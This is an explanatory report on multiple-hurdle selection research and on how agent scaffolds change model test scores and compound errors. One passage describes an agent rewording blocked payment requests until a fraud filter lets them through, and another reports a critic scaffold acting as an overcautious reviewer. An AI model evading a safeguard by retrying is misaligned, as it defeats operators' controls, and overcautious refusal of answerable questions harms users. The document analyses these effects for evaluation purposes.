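*Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs* (Mendoza, Bard and colleagues, 2004) extends the analysis to several hurdles in a row. One of its examples is the selection of U.S. airport screeners. Applicants who met minimum requirements took a set of computerized tests, which 48% passed. Those who passed then had an interview, a physical test and a medical evaluation, which 86% passed. Their job offers still depended on a background check.

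Suppose an employer gives all applicants an exam, interviews those who pass, and hires those who also pass the interview. Every correlation with performance calculated from only the people hired is biased. But some regressions, which estimate how much an outcome changes with each extra point on a test, remain accurate.

| What the regression predicts | From which scores | In which group | Biased? |
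|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Exam and interview together | People hired | No |
| Performance | Exam alone | People hired | Yes |
| Performance | Interview alone | People hired | Yes |
| Interview score | Exam | Everyone interviewed | No |
| Interview score | Exam | People hired | Yes |

A regression stays accurate when it includes every score used to select the group. If an analyst leaves out the exam, the interview appears to matter less than it does. The weaker interviewees all passed the exam, so they are better workers on average than other applicants who would interview equally badly. Although a larger sample makes the estimate more precise, Mendoza and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove this bias.

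They address range restriction by treating it as a missing-data problem. The employer has exam scores for everyone, interview scores for some applicants and performance ratings for fewer still. If an analyst could fill the gaps sensibly, they could then estimate the correlations in the full pool.

Whether that is possible depends on why the data are missing. If the employer hired by lottery, performance ratings would be "missing completely at random". Mendoza and colleagues rely on a weaker condition, confusingly called "missing at random". It requires that, among people with the same recorded scores, the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on the rating. An employer meets this condition by basing its decisions only on exam and interview scores and keeping both sets of scores, including those of the people it rejected.

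The condition fails if a manager sometimes hires on an unrecorded impression, if the strongest candidates choose not to apply, or if people leave before their first appraisal for reasons the records don't show. The analyst can't detect such a failure from the data and has to know how the employer chose. If the employer used a strict cutoff, nobody hired has scores as low as those of the people rejected, so the analyst must also assume that the relationship observed above the cutoff continues below it.

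If the condition holds, the analyst can use multiple imputation. A program replaces each missing value with one drawn at random from the range of values that the recorded scores predict. It repeats this to make several complete datasets, calculates the correlation in each, and combines the results. The variation between datasets shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Mendoza and colleagues simulated 300 applicants who took two tests. In the population, each test correlated at 0.5 with performance and with the other test, so each explained 25% of the variance in performance. They kept the top 200 applicants on the first test, then the top 100 of those on the second.

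| Method | Variance explained by the first test | Variance explained by the second test |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 25% | 25% |
| No correction | 6% | 7% |
| Correction formulas | 14% | 17% |
| 10 imputations | 9% | 12% |
| 20 imputations | 17% | 21% |

An employer who made no correction might have discarded two good tests. Every correction brought the estimates closer to the full value, but none recovered it completely. Still, this is a single simulated sample, and the large difference between 10 and 20 imputations on the same data suggests that the estimates were unstable. Mendoza and colleagues endorse reporting the corrected and uncorrected correlations together.

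Earlier selection also narrows the measured gap between groups on a later test, as it did for the interview in the three-stage hiring example. Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2001) simulated two-stage hiring in *Prior Selection Causes Biased Estimates of Standardized Ethnic Group Differences*. They found that the second test's gap was understated by 30% to 70% when the first test passed few people, the groups differed widely on it, and the two tests correlated above 0.30. One interview can therefore look fairer than another in published research only because the employers who used it had screened applicants more strictly beforehand.

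### Hurdles and weighted sums

An employer can avoid hurdles by giving every applicant every test and ranking them on a weighted sum of the scores, so that strength on one test makes up for weakness on another. *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions* (Ock and Oswald, 2018) compared this method with hurdles by simulation. The weighted sum selected people with higher expected performance and, in most conditions, gave the employer more value overall, although testing everyone costs more.

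Hurdles do worse because they discard information. They reject an applicant who narrowly fails one test and excels on the others, and they treat someone who barely passed the exam the same as someone who got the top score.

How much they lose depends on the design. *Reproducing canonical examples from the literature*, part of the documentation for the software package personnelSelectionUtility, has two examples based on the work of Ock and Oswald. Applicants face four separate hurdles with equal pass rates, and the people hired perform 0.75 standard deviations above the applicant average, compared with 1.05 for those hired using a weighted sum that selects 10%. But the four tests correlate, so people who pass one tend to pass the others, and the hurdles let through 16% of applicants instead of the intended 10%. On the same assumptions, a weighted sum that also selected 16% would give about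 0.90, so about half its apparent advantage comes from selecting fewer people.

The hurdles in personnelSelectionUtility's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* are better arranged. The first is a weighted sum of three cheap tests, and the second is an interview that 80% pass. The hurdles and the full weighted sum each select 20% of applicants. Average performance among those hired is 0.586 with the full weighted sum and 0.570 with the hurdles, a difference too small to establish with 1,000 simulated hires. For 500 applicants, the full weighted sum costs $500,000 and the hurdles cost $162,500, because only 125 people reach the $900 interview under the hurdles.

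Badly chosen cutoffs can make a selection process with more tests perform worse than one with fewer. In calculations by De Corte and colleagues, an employer who hires 20% of applicants using a cognitive test and an interview gets an average performance of 0.525. Adding a measure of conscientiousness raises the average to 0.532 if 80% of those who take it pass. If only 41% pass, and the other two cutoffs are relaxed to keep the number of hires the same, the average drops to 0.468. All three tests predict performance, but the strictest cutoff is now on the weakest predictor.

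That process also had the best Black–white ratio of the 22 that De Corte and colleagues examined, so an employer might still prefer it. Sackett and Roth compared 14 selection rules in *Multi-stage selection strategies* (1996) and likewise concluded that the best rule depends on how much the employer values performance and minority representation.

Weighted sums can go wrong too. Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues, in *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017), show that adding a second valid test can leave a process less valid than the first test alone if the employer uses equal weights or hurdles instead of the best weights. For two tests with validities R₁ and R₂ that correlate at c, the validity of their equally weighted sum is

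(R₁ + R₂) / √(2 + 2c).

If two tests have validities of 0.50 and 0.25, the sum of their scores has a validity of 0.53 when the tests are uncorrelated, but 0.47 when they correlate at 0.3. The best weights would raise the latter to 0.51. Murphy (2019), in *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity*, shows that the outcome depends on the trade-off between the tests' validities and their correlation with each other, not just on how much weaker the added test is. An employer therefore can't tell from a test's own validity whether adding it will help.

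### How far the comparison with agents holds

None of these hiring studies covers AI agents, so applying them to agents is an inference. The closest match to the second hurdle in a hiring process is a filter that its developer validated on raw test cases but that in practice runs only on what an earlier filter let through.

Suppose both of the refund shop's fraud filters give every payment a suspicion score, and each score correlates at 0.5 with the true risk. The first filter blocks the most suspicious tenth of payments. By the formula for indirect restriction, the second filter's validity on the remaining payments falls to 0.44 if the two scores correlate at 0.8, but only to 0.49 if they correlate at 0.2. If the first filter blocked half the payments, it would fall to 0.35 and 0.48 respectively. Fraud is rare and its scores are seldom normally distributed, so real figures would differ,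 but a second filter that closely resembles the first should still lose more validity than one that doesn't.

A shop could also make the opposite mistake. If it judged the second filter only on the payments that reached it, it might discard the filter as weak, even if the filter would work well in place of the first.

Like the employer, the shop is missing data, because it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. To correct for this, it needs a record of the first filter's scores and of every case in which an employee overruled the filter. The shop can also run both filters on invented payments that it knows to be honest or fraudulent, whereas an employer can't invent applicants and observe how they would have performed. It could also release a random sample of small blocked payments and check which were fraudulent, which would cost far less than hiring a random sample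 of rejected applicants.

The case for weighted sums also seems to carry over. Two filters with separate thresholds work as hurdles, so a payment that gets a moderately suspicious score from both can pass both. A threshold on the sum of the two scores could stop it.

The comparison is weaker when stages alter cases as well as remove them. The person who reaches an interview is the same person who took the exam, and corrections for range restriction assume that selection changes only the mix of people. In an agent, the scaffold may split or summarize a message before a filter receives it. If the summary omits an earlier refund, the relationship between the filter's score and the true risk changes, and correcting for the mix of cases can't restore it. The Wikipedia passages that changed safety filters' verdicts are a similar case.

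Agents can also retry a stage that blocked them. In hiring, a rejected applicant normally leaves the process, so each stage handles a subset of the people from the stage before, and the methods of Mendoza and colleagues use that pattern. An agent whose payment request is blocked may reword it and try again. If a filter stops 90% of improper requests and every attempt is independent, an agent that tries up to three times will get about 27% of them through. The filter's 10% pass rate on single requests would then greatly understate how often improper payments go out.

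Finally, a later stage of an agent can repair an earlier error, whereas an interviewer can't bring back an applicant whom the exam wrongly rejected. For example, the refund agent's scaffold replaces a wrong amount with the one in the order records.

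## How a scaffold changes what a model's test score means

Scoring a model alone measures how it answers the testers' prompts. Inside an agent, the model answers prompts that the scaffold assembles, partly from the model's own earlier output.

### From the user's question to the model's prompt

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a scaffold as three procedures around a model. One builds the context, which is everything the model receives on a given turn: instructions, descriptions of the tools and some or all of the history. Another carries out the action that the model proposes and updates the state of the task. The third decides when to stop. Until then, each turn runs as follows:

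context = C(state), action = model(context), new state = U(state, action).

After the first turn, the context therefore depends on what the model did before.

Take a question from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. A short passage mentions two people, and the question asks which of them did something. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is an option such as "not answerable". A model tested directly receives the passage, the question and all the options. Under a map-reduce scaffold, the same model handles the question in three steps:

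1. A decomposition call replaces the benchmark's instructions with new ones, which ask the model to break the question into sub-questions.
2. Several worker calls each receive one sub-question, usually without the answer options, and reply in free text.
3. A final call receives the original question and its options, together with the workers' replies, and picks an option.

The model's last choice therefore rests partly on replies to questions that the benchmark never asked.

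### Six models under three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how such changes affect the safety scores of six models in their February 2026 versions: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. It used four benchmarks. The first is BBQ, and the second is TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The third combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fourth tests for sycophancy, or agreeing to please the user, by describing a user with strong opinions and counting how often the model resists agreeing.

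Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds: map-reduce, ReAct and a critic scaffold. In ReAct, the model reasons in a loop and can call simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first copy's answer before a possible revision. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting data and analyzed 60,112 scored evaluations.

Pooled across models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. The 7.3-percentage-point drop under map-reduce means one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two drops, of 0.8 points each, are within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

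The pooled figures hide large differences between the benchmarks:

| Change from direct answers, in points | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The critic's average effect is close to zero because a substantial loss on BBQ nearly cancels gains elsewhere. It is instructed to look for biased answers, among other faults. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those whose passage doesn't. An overcautious reviewer would produce this pattern.

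In another experiment in the study, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied only the wording of the review instructions. Minimal instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in every model. Aggressive warnings about bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Aggressive warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. Since the number of calls was constant, these differences came from the wording of the scaffold's prompts.

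### The options that workers never received

To find out why map-reduce did so much damage, Gringras recorded what each call received in a sample of runs. Markers of answer options appeared in 75 of 150 decomposition calls (not every question had options) but in only 8 of 423 worker calls. Gringras then built a variant that added the options to every worker's prompt and ran it on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

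| Correct answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options seem to explain most of the loss for Opus 4.6 and none of it for Llama 4, but these estimates are rough. GPT-5.2's true recovery could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 67%. The variant also told workers to consider the options, and that change in wording may have contributed to the recovery.

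Not every map-reduce scaffold has this fault. The map-reduce chain in LangChain, a widely used agent framework, gives its workers the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with this chain, compared with 28 for Gringras's version. The sample is small, but someone who knew only that an agent used map-reduce could not have predicted the loss.

### The same questions with and without options

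Gringras also tested the effect of answer format separately by giving five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Without options, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The format alone moved these scores by about 5 to 20 points. It also changed which model resisted sycophancy best, from GPT-5.2 with options to Opus 4.6 without them.

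These gaps may come from how the answers were scored rather than from how the models behaved. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. If that judge was lenient, the open-ended scores are too high. Another language model audited 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found no leniency, but Gringras recommends a blind check by people.

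Scoring errors can produce effects of this size. When Gringras compared commercial agent frameworks, the program that extracted answers misread the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, so one framework seemed to trail another by 48 points on a factual test. Fixing the program cut the gap to 15 points. A keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

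The format experiment doesn't fully explain the map-reduce result either. Removing the answer options raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered scores on both, even though it also hides the options from the workers. One likely reason is that map-reduce restores the options at the end, so the model has to match one to replies that the workers wrote without seeing the choices.

### Opposite movements and small shares of variance

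Average sycophancy resistance was almost the same with map-reduce (34.2%) as with direct answers (33.8%). But on the same questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's resistance from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras offers a tentative explanation. When a model split up a question, it sometimes copied the user's political leanings, values or stated opinions into the sub-questions. Opus 4.6 did so on about half the items and Llama 4 on about a quarter. Across the models, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic when the sub-questions included these details, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. So a scaffold that drops context might help a model if that context would have misled it. The analysis was exploratory and shows only an association.

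In the whole dataset, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The scaffold's share is small mostly because it compares the variance between average safety rates with the much larger variance among individual answers. The four average safety rates, from 75.9% down to 68.6%, have a variance of about 0.0009. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% are safe, so the variance among answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The first variance is a little under 0.5% of the second. The small share of variance and the extra failure in every 14 questions therefore describe the same effect. Even if map-reduce had lowered the safety rate by 20 points and the other scaffolds had not lowered it at all, the scaffold's share would have been below 4%.

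The share also excludes effects that depend on the benchmark or the model, because the analysis counts those separately. DeepSeek's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds, a gap nobody could predict from the average effect.

The study has other limits. Three of its four benchmarks are multiple-choice, which makes them unusually vulnerable to a scaffold that loses answer options. Its scaffolds are simple defaults, and its ReAct agent had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search, so the near-zero result for ReAct may not hold for an agent that browses the web. Gringras built the test software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving that model out reduces the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points. The benchmarks measure properties such as bias and truthfulness, not whether an agent would help build a weapon or deceive its operator.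 Running them through the map-reduce scaffold is likely to lower scores, but that doesn't establish that a deployed agent would treat people more unfairly.

### Coding, customer service and code analysis

Experiments on ability, as opposed to safety, are similarly divided, and several find small average effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 642 programming tasks under three scaffolds. One scaffold offered only a command line, and the others added tools for reading and editing files. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Token use could vary more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another.

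*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores vary by 4.9 points across five scaffolds when the model is fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models when the scaffold is fixed. Across the many benchmarks collected in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects.

Two of these results are weaker evidence than they appear. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% or more of the programming tasks under every scaffold, which left little room for a difference. The Harbor-Index analysis estimates one effect per scaffold across all models, so a scaffold that helped one model and hurt another equally would appear to have no effect.

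Other comparisons show wide gaps between scaffolds. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the original SWE-bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark fell from 66.7% to 40.0% when the testers changed one scaffold setting. Each condition had 15 tasks, so the drop was four tasks, and much of it could be due to chance.

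Giving a model more freedom can make an agent worse. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had models answer questions about Java programs using Joern, a code-analysis tool with its own query language. In the direct design, the model wrote the query. In the structured design, it filled in a short form that ordinary software turned into a query. In the agent design, it chose freely among five tools for up to ten steps. The largest Qwen model was right in 43.3% of trials with the direct design, 58.3% with the structured design and 25.0% with the agent design, even though the agent design used about eight times as many tokens.

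Narasimhan thinks this happened because a form leaves less room for error than an unfamiliar query language, and because one wrong step in a loop can spoil the later ones. But the study used only 20 tasks and models from 2024, and the software behind the form covered every task. The grading may also have disadvantaged the agent, because it compared the agent's written answer with the raw output of a reference query. The study supports the structured design for questions its designer could anticipate, but it provides little evidence about open-ended work.

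### Which parts of a scaffold matter

Wang and colleagues ran five models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in average scores, the scaffold for 12%, the particular pairing of model and scaffold for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the rest. In the programming study, the scaffold accounted for only 0.3%, but Dan and colleagues analyzed every task separately, so differences between tasks and between runs made up almost all of the variance. Excluding those differences from both studies, the scaffold and its pairing with the model account for roughly 20% of the remaining variance in the programming study and 29% in the medical one.

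Much of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the agent answered at all. On two of the four kinds of medical task, the share of runs with a usable answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A low score may therefore mean the scaffold ran out of time rather than that the model lacked the knowledge.

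Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold of their own and switched off one feature at a time:

- Without summaries of earlier steps, the history outgrew the space available in 67 of 72 browser runs with the model Qwen3.6, and its success rate fell by 39 points.
- Without a written plan on every turn, GPT-OSS-120B lost 18 points on the browser tasks, and Qwen3.6 lost none.
- With the tools hidden behind a search function, Qwen3.6 found the right tool but then called it in a way the scaffold rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations and tripled the number of tokens, though the score stayed the same.

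A test of the model alone would reveal none of these effects, and the plan's effect depends on which model receives it.

### Ranking models and ranking complete agents

Averages are useful to someone who wants to know whether the choice of model or of scaffold usually matters more, and in most of these studies it is the model. They don't tell a developer what one configuration will do. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put numbers on this distinction using nine agent benchmarks. They define the reliability of a ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

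M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(ts)).

Here M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. MT is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than on others, and MS is the variance from models doing better under some scaffolds than under others. E is all remaining variance, t is the number of tasks, and s is the number of scaffolds.

Adding tasks shrinks MT/t and E/(ts) but does not change MS/s. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of any of the nine model rankings by at most 0.10. For one web-browsing benchmark, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The reliabilities of the model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, compared with 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold. The estimates for models are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds,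 and testing more scaffolds would reduce that uncertainty.

Test scores may still depend on the scaffold as models improve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models under seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success (correlation −0.73), but not on the share of tasks completed with full credit (+0.16).

Using the model company's own scaffold doesn't guarantee a developer the best score. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two benchmarks but trailed the independent OpenHands on a third, and OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT its highest score. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the pairings of model and scaffold that performed tasks best were not the same as those that most reliably finished with a valid result. If the refund shop picks its model from one ranking and its scaffold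 from another, it still has no test result for the agent that combines them.

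## How errors pass between stages and why a better part can make the whole worse

A developer who has no test result for a complete agent may try to calculate one from the results for its steps. The usual rule multiplies the steps' success rates. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets 20 steps in a row right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In general, for N steps that each succeed with probability p,

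P(all N steps correct) = p^N.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use the rule to argue that 99% accuracy per step is too low for long workflows, because a model with that accuracy would complete only 36.6% of 100-step workflows. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells agents.

The p^N rule gives an agent's true success rate only if every step is necessary and equally difficult, an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and nothing later repairs an error. Agents break all of these assumptions, and their true success rate can be higher or lower than p^N.

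A more general version drops the assumptions about difficulty and independence by multiplying conditional rates, as with the hurdles in hiring:

P(all correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1 correct) × …

But a developer who tested each step on inputs they chose doesn't have those conditional rates. Even this version gives only the chance of a run with no errors, and an agent that repairs its mistakes can succeed despite making some.

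### Easy and hard tasks

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 99% success rate at each step, and half are hard, with a 91% rate, for an average of 95%. Over 20 steps, the agent completes 82% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. It would complete 36% if every task had a 95% success rate at each step.

| Steps completed | Tasks still on track | Easy tasks among them | Chance of an error at the next step |
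|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 70% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 48% | 84% | 2.3% |

The agent's error rate on any single task never changes, but the agent seems to become more reliable as it goes because it fails the hard tasks early, leaving the easier ones. Similarly, the first of two filters removes the crude frauds.

Differences between tasks always raise the success rate above the rule's prediction, but differences between the steps of one task lower it. If every task had ten steps with a 99% chance of success and ten with a 91% chance, the agent would complete 35% of tasks, slightly fewer than the rule predicts.

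This distinction is central to a debate about how agents fail on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues had measured agents by their time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of a task is constant. The time horizon would then be a half-life, with the agent's success rate halving each time the task grew by that length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 80% of the tasks that take a person about 19 minutes.

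Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the scale. If κ is 1, the chance of failing in the next minute is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, and Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in 2026. This matters to anyone who needs high reliability, because with a κ of 0.6, the agent with a one-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes.

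Ord concluded in 2026 that an agent's failure rate declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that results from many different tasks can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Ord had noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote. If the rate falls only because hard tasks fail early and drop out, an agent halfway through a particular job is no safer than it was at the start, and its owner has no reason to check it less.

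### Chains of separately tested segments

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared the multiplication rule with the results of real agents. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Their benchmark has 13 artificial business systems, called worlds, each with a storyline of up to 20 segments. In a typical segment, a request has failed because an access token expired, and the agent has to renew the token and fetch a reading.

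Each segment is also a separate task. Before including a segment, Wan and colleagues checked that its automatic grader rejected deliberately spoiled solutions and that a weaker model could solve it in at least three of ten attempts. A 20-segment chain uses the same world but starts at the beginning and gives the agent one goal, centered on the last segment. Some later segments require an identifier that the agent can get only in an earlier one. Nineteen models attempted each task five times.

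GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the single segments, so the rule predicts that it would complete 0.949²⁰, or 35%, of the 20-segment chains. It completed 72.7%. That figure comes from only 11 worlds, but even the lower end of its 90% confidence interval (45.5% to 90.9%) is above the prediction. Across all 19 models on nine worlds, the rule predicts 41.4%, and the actual rate was 74.4%. The 41.4% prediction uses a separate success rate for each model in each world, so differences between models or between worlds don't explain the gap.

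Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the grader checks only part of a chain, namely the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that a later segment depends on. Successful 20-segment runs made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per segment, so agents evidently did not have to do everything the single tasks had required. This could explain much of the gap between the predicted and actual results. If only six of the 20 segments had mattered, the rule would have predicted 73% for GPT-5.5, almost exactly what it achieved.

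The other explanation is that a model that completes a world's early segments tends to complete its later ones too. Failures are concentrated, with two of the nine worlds accounting for about 169 of the 219 failed runs. In nearly all of these, the agent put the system into the correct state but reported its answer wrongly or incompletely. In the other seven worlds, agents completed about 92% of the 20-segment chains, roughly the same as their success rate on single segments.

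Repeated runs show the same concentration. The leading models passed about 88% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally hard for them, they would have passed all five attempts on about 53% of tasks. Their actual rate of passing all five was only 2 to 4 points below their average, so they mostly failed the same tasks every time.

Wan and colleagues don't measure how much each explanation contributes. Their results show that multiplying single-segment scores doesn't accurately predict performance on these chains, but they don't show that agents succeed on long chains in which every step is necessary.

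The benchmark also had a fault that Wan and colleagues' checks on single segments could not have revealed, because it arose only when they assembled the chains. In 18 of the 226 chains, none of which any model ever passed, the grader checks intermediate steps that the shortened instructions don't mention. A reference solution passes, so the chains are solvable, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the instructions or the models' abilities are to blame. Two of the 11 full-length worlds have this problem at 20 segments, and excluding them raises GPT-5.5's score from 72.7% to 88.9%.

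### One wrong customer record

Other experiments show errors spreading from step to step. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks across 23 real web applications, such as accounting and customer management software. Most tasks took more than 100 actions. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the points for intermediate checkpoints but completed only 3.8% of the tasks.

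Shi and colleagues explain this gap with the multiplication rule. If an agent passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, it would pass 12 in a row only 54% of the time. But the agents did better than the rule predicts. If each of ten checkpoints had an independent 44% chance of being passed, an agent would pass them all about 0.03% of the time. The actual completion rate was more than 100 times higher, presumably because some tasks were much easier than others.

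Better evidence that errors spread comes from inside the tasks. Every model passed fewer late checkpoints than early ones. Late steps might be harder, or some agents might have stopped too soon, but one case shows an error carrying over. Claude Opus 4.6 had to record invoices and a payment for a company called Arcturus Digital. On a confusing form, it created a customer record for the company's contact person, Elena Vasquez, and then attached all the later bookkeeping to her. When a balance report listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, the agent took that as confirmation. It lost 1 of 33 points directly for the wrong customer type and 9 more on later checks because of the same error.

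An error that spreads like this makes the later steps look worse than they are. The invoices failed because they belonged to the wrong customer, so the agent's low score on them is weak evidence of how well it can write an invoice. Retesting the agent with a correct customer record would separate invoice-writing errors from those passed on by earlier steps, as *ADRA-Bank* does with its isolated and end-to-end modes.

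Errors that pass unnoticed can do more harm than errors that stop the work. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested both kinds on agents that worked out the sales tax on 40 invented cross-border transactions through five linked decisions. The arrangements ranged from one agent that made all five decisions to five agents that made one each. When Santos made a worker time out or a shared tool fail, accuracy held up in every arrangement. When he inserted a single false record in the correct format, accuracy fell in every arrangement, and it fell most where agents with narrow tasks shared the work. This was a small pilot with one family of models, but a plausible explanation is that software can detect a missing answer and ask again, whereas a false answer in the correct format doesn't trigger a retry.

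### Correct parts that fail and faulty parts that succeed

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested individual stages and the whole pipeline on the same 57 scientific tasks. Each task requires a program that reconstructs an image from raw measurements, such as those from a CT scanner or a network of radio telescopes. In the first test, the model wrote a plan and experts judged whether it was sound. In the second, the model received a correct plan and wrote three modules of code, and automatic tests checked every function. In the third, the model had to produce a complete working program from the task description, with up to five rounds of revision.

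For Claude Opus 4.6, the complete programs succeeded as follows:

| | All modules had passed | At least one module had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan was sound | 5 of 7 | 8 of 22 |
| Plan was unsound | 1 of 6 | 3 of 22 |

The model passed the planning test on 51% of tasks and the module tests on 23%. Multiplying these gives 12%, but 30% of the complete programs worked. Of the 17 successes, 12 came on tasks where the model had failed at least one planning or module test. Two of the seven tasks on which it had passed every test still failed. Chen and colleagues attribute those two failures to integration errors, meaning mismatched data shapes or variable names between files. Seven tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and because the model wrote the complete programs in separate attempts, some of the 12 successes may only mean that it did better on a second try.

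Other successes clearly involved repair. In one CT task, the model's modules had failed their tests because of a wrong convention. The model found the mistake when the complete program ran and produced mismatched array sizes and large errors in the image. In a black hole task, the plan wrongly left out a description of how the image moves between frames. The program still passed because the test data moved slowly enough for a simpler description to work.

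Chen and colleagues also describe an error that is hard to notice. One method of imaging objects around a corner needs wave amplitudes, but the sensor records light intensity, so the program has to apply a time correction and take a square root. None of the seven models planned both operations. A program without them runs normally and produces a plausible but wrong image, so repeated revision can't help much.

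### A model of error, repair and failure

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model that adds repair to the multiplication rule. At any step, a run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. A clean run has probability q of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, or stays contaminated. In the refund agent, contamination might be a wrong order number in the agent's notes, and failure might be a payment to the wrong person.

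Take 1,000 runs with q = 3%, r = 25% and b = 5%. After one step, 970 are clean and 30 are contaminated. At the second step, the agent repairs 7.5 of those 30 on average, 1.5 fail, and about 29 clean runs pick up new errors. That leaves about 948 clean, 50 contaminated and 1.5 failed. Repeating the calculation for 100 steps gives the last row of this table:

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Failed |
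|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 10% | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |

The multiplication rule gives 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%, which matches the first row. It is the special case in which nobody repairs anything.

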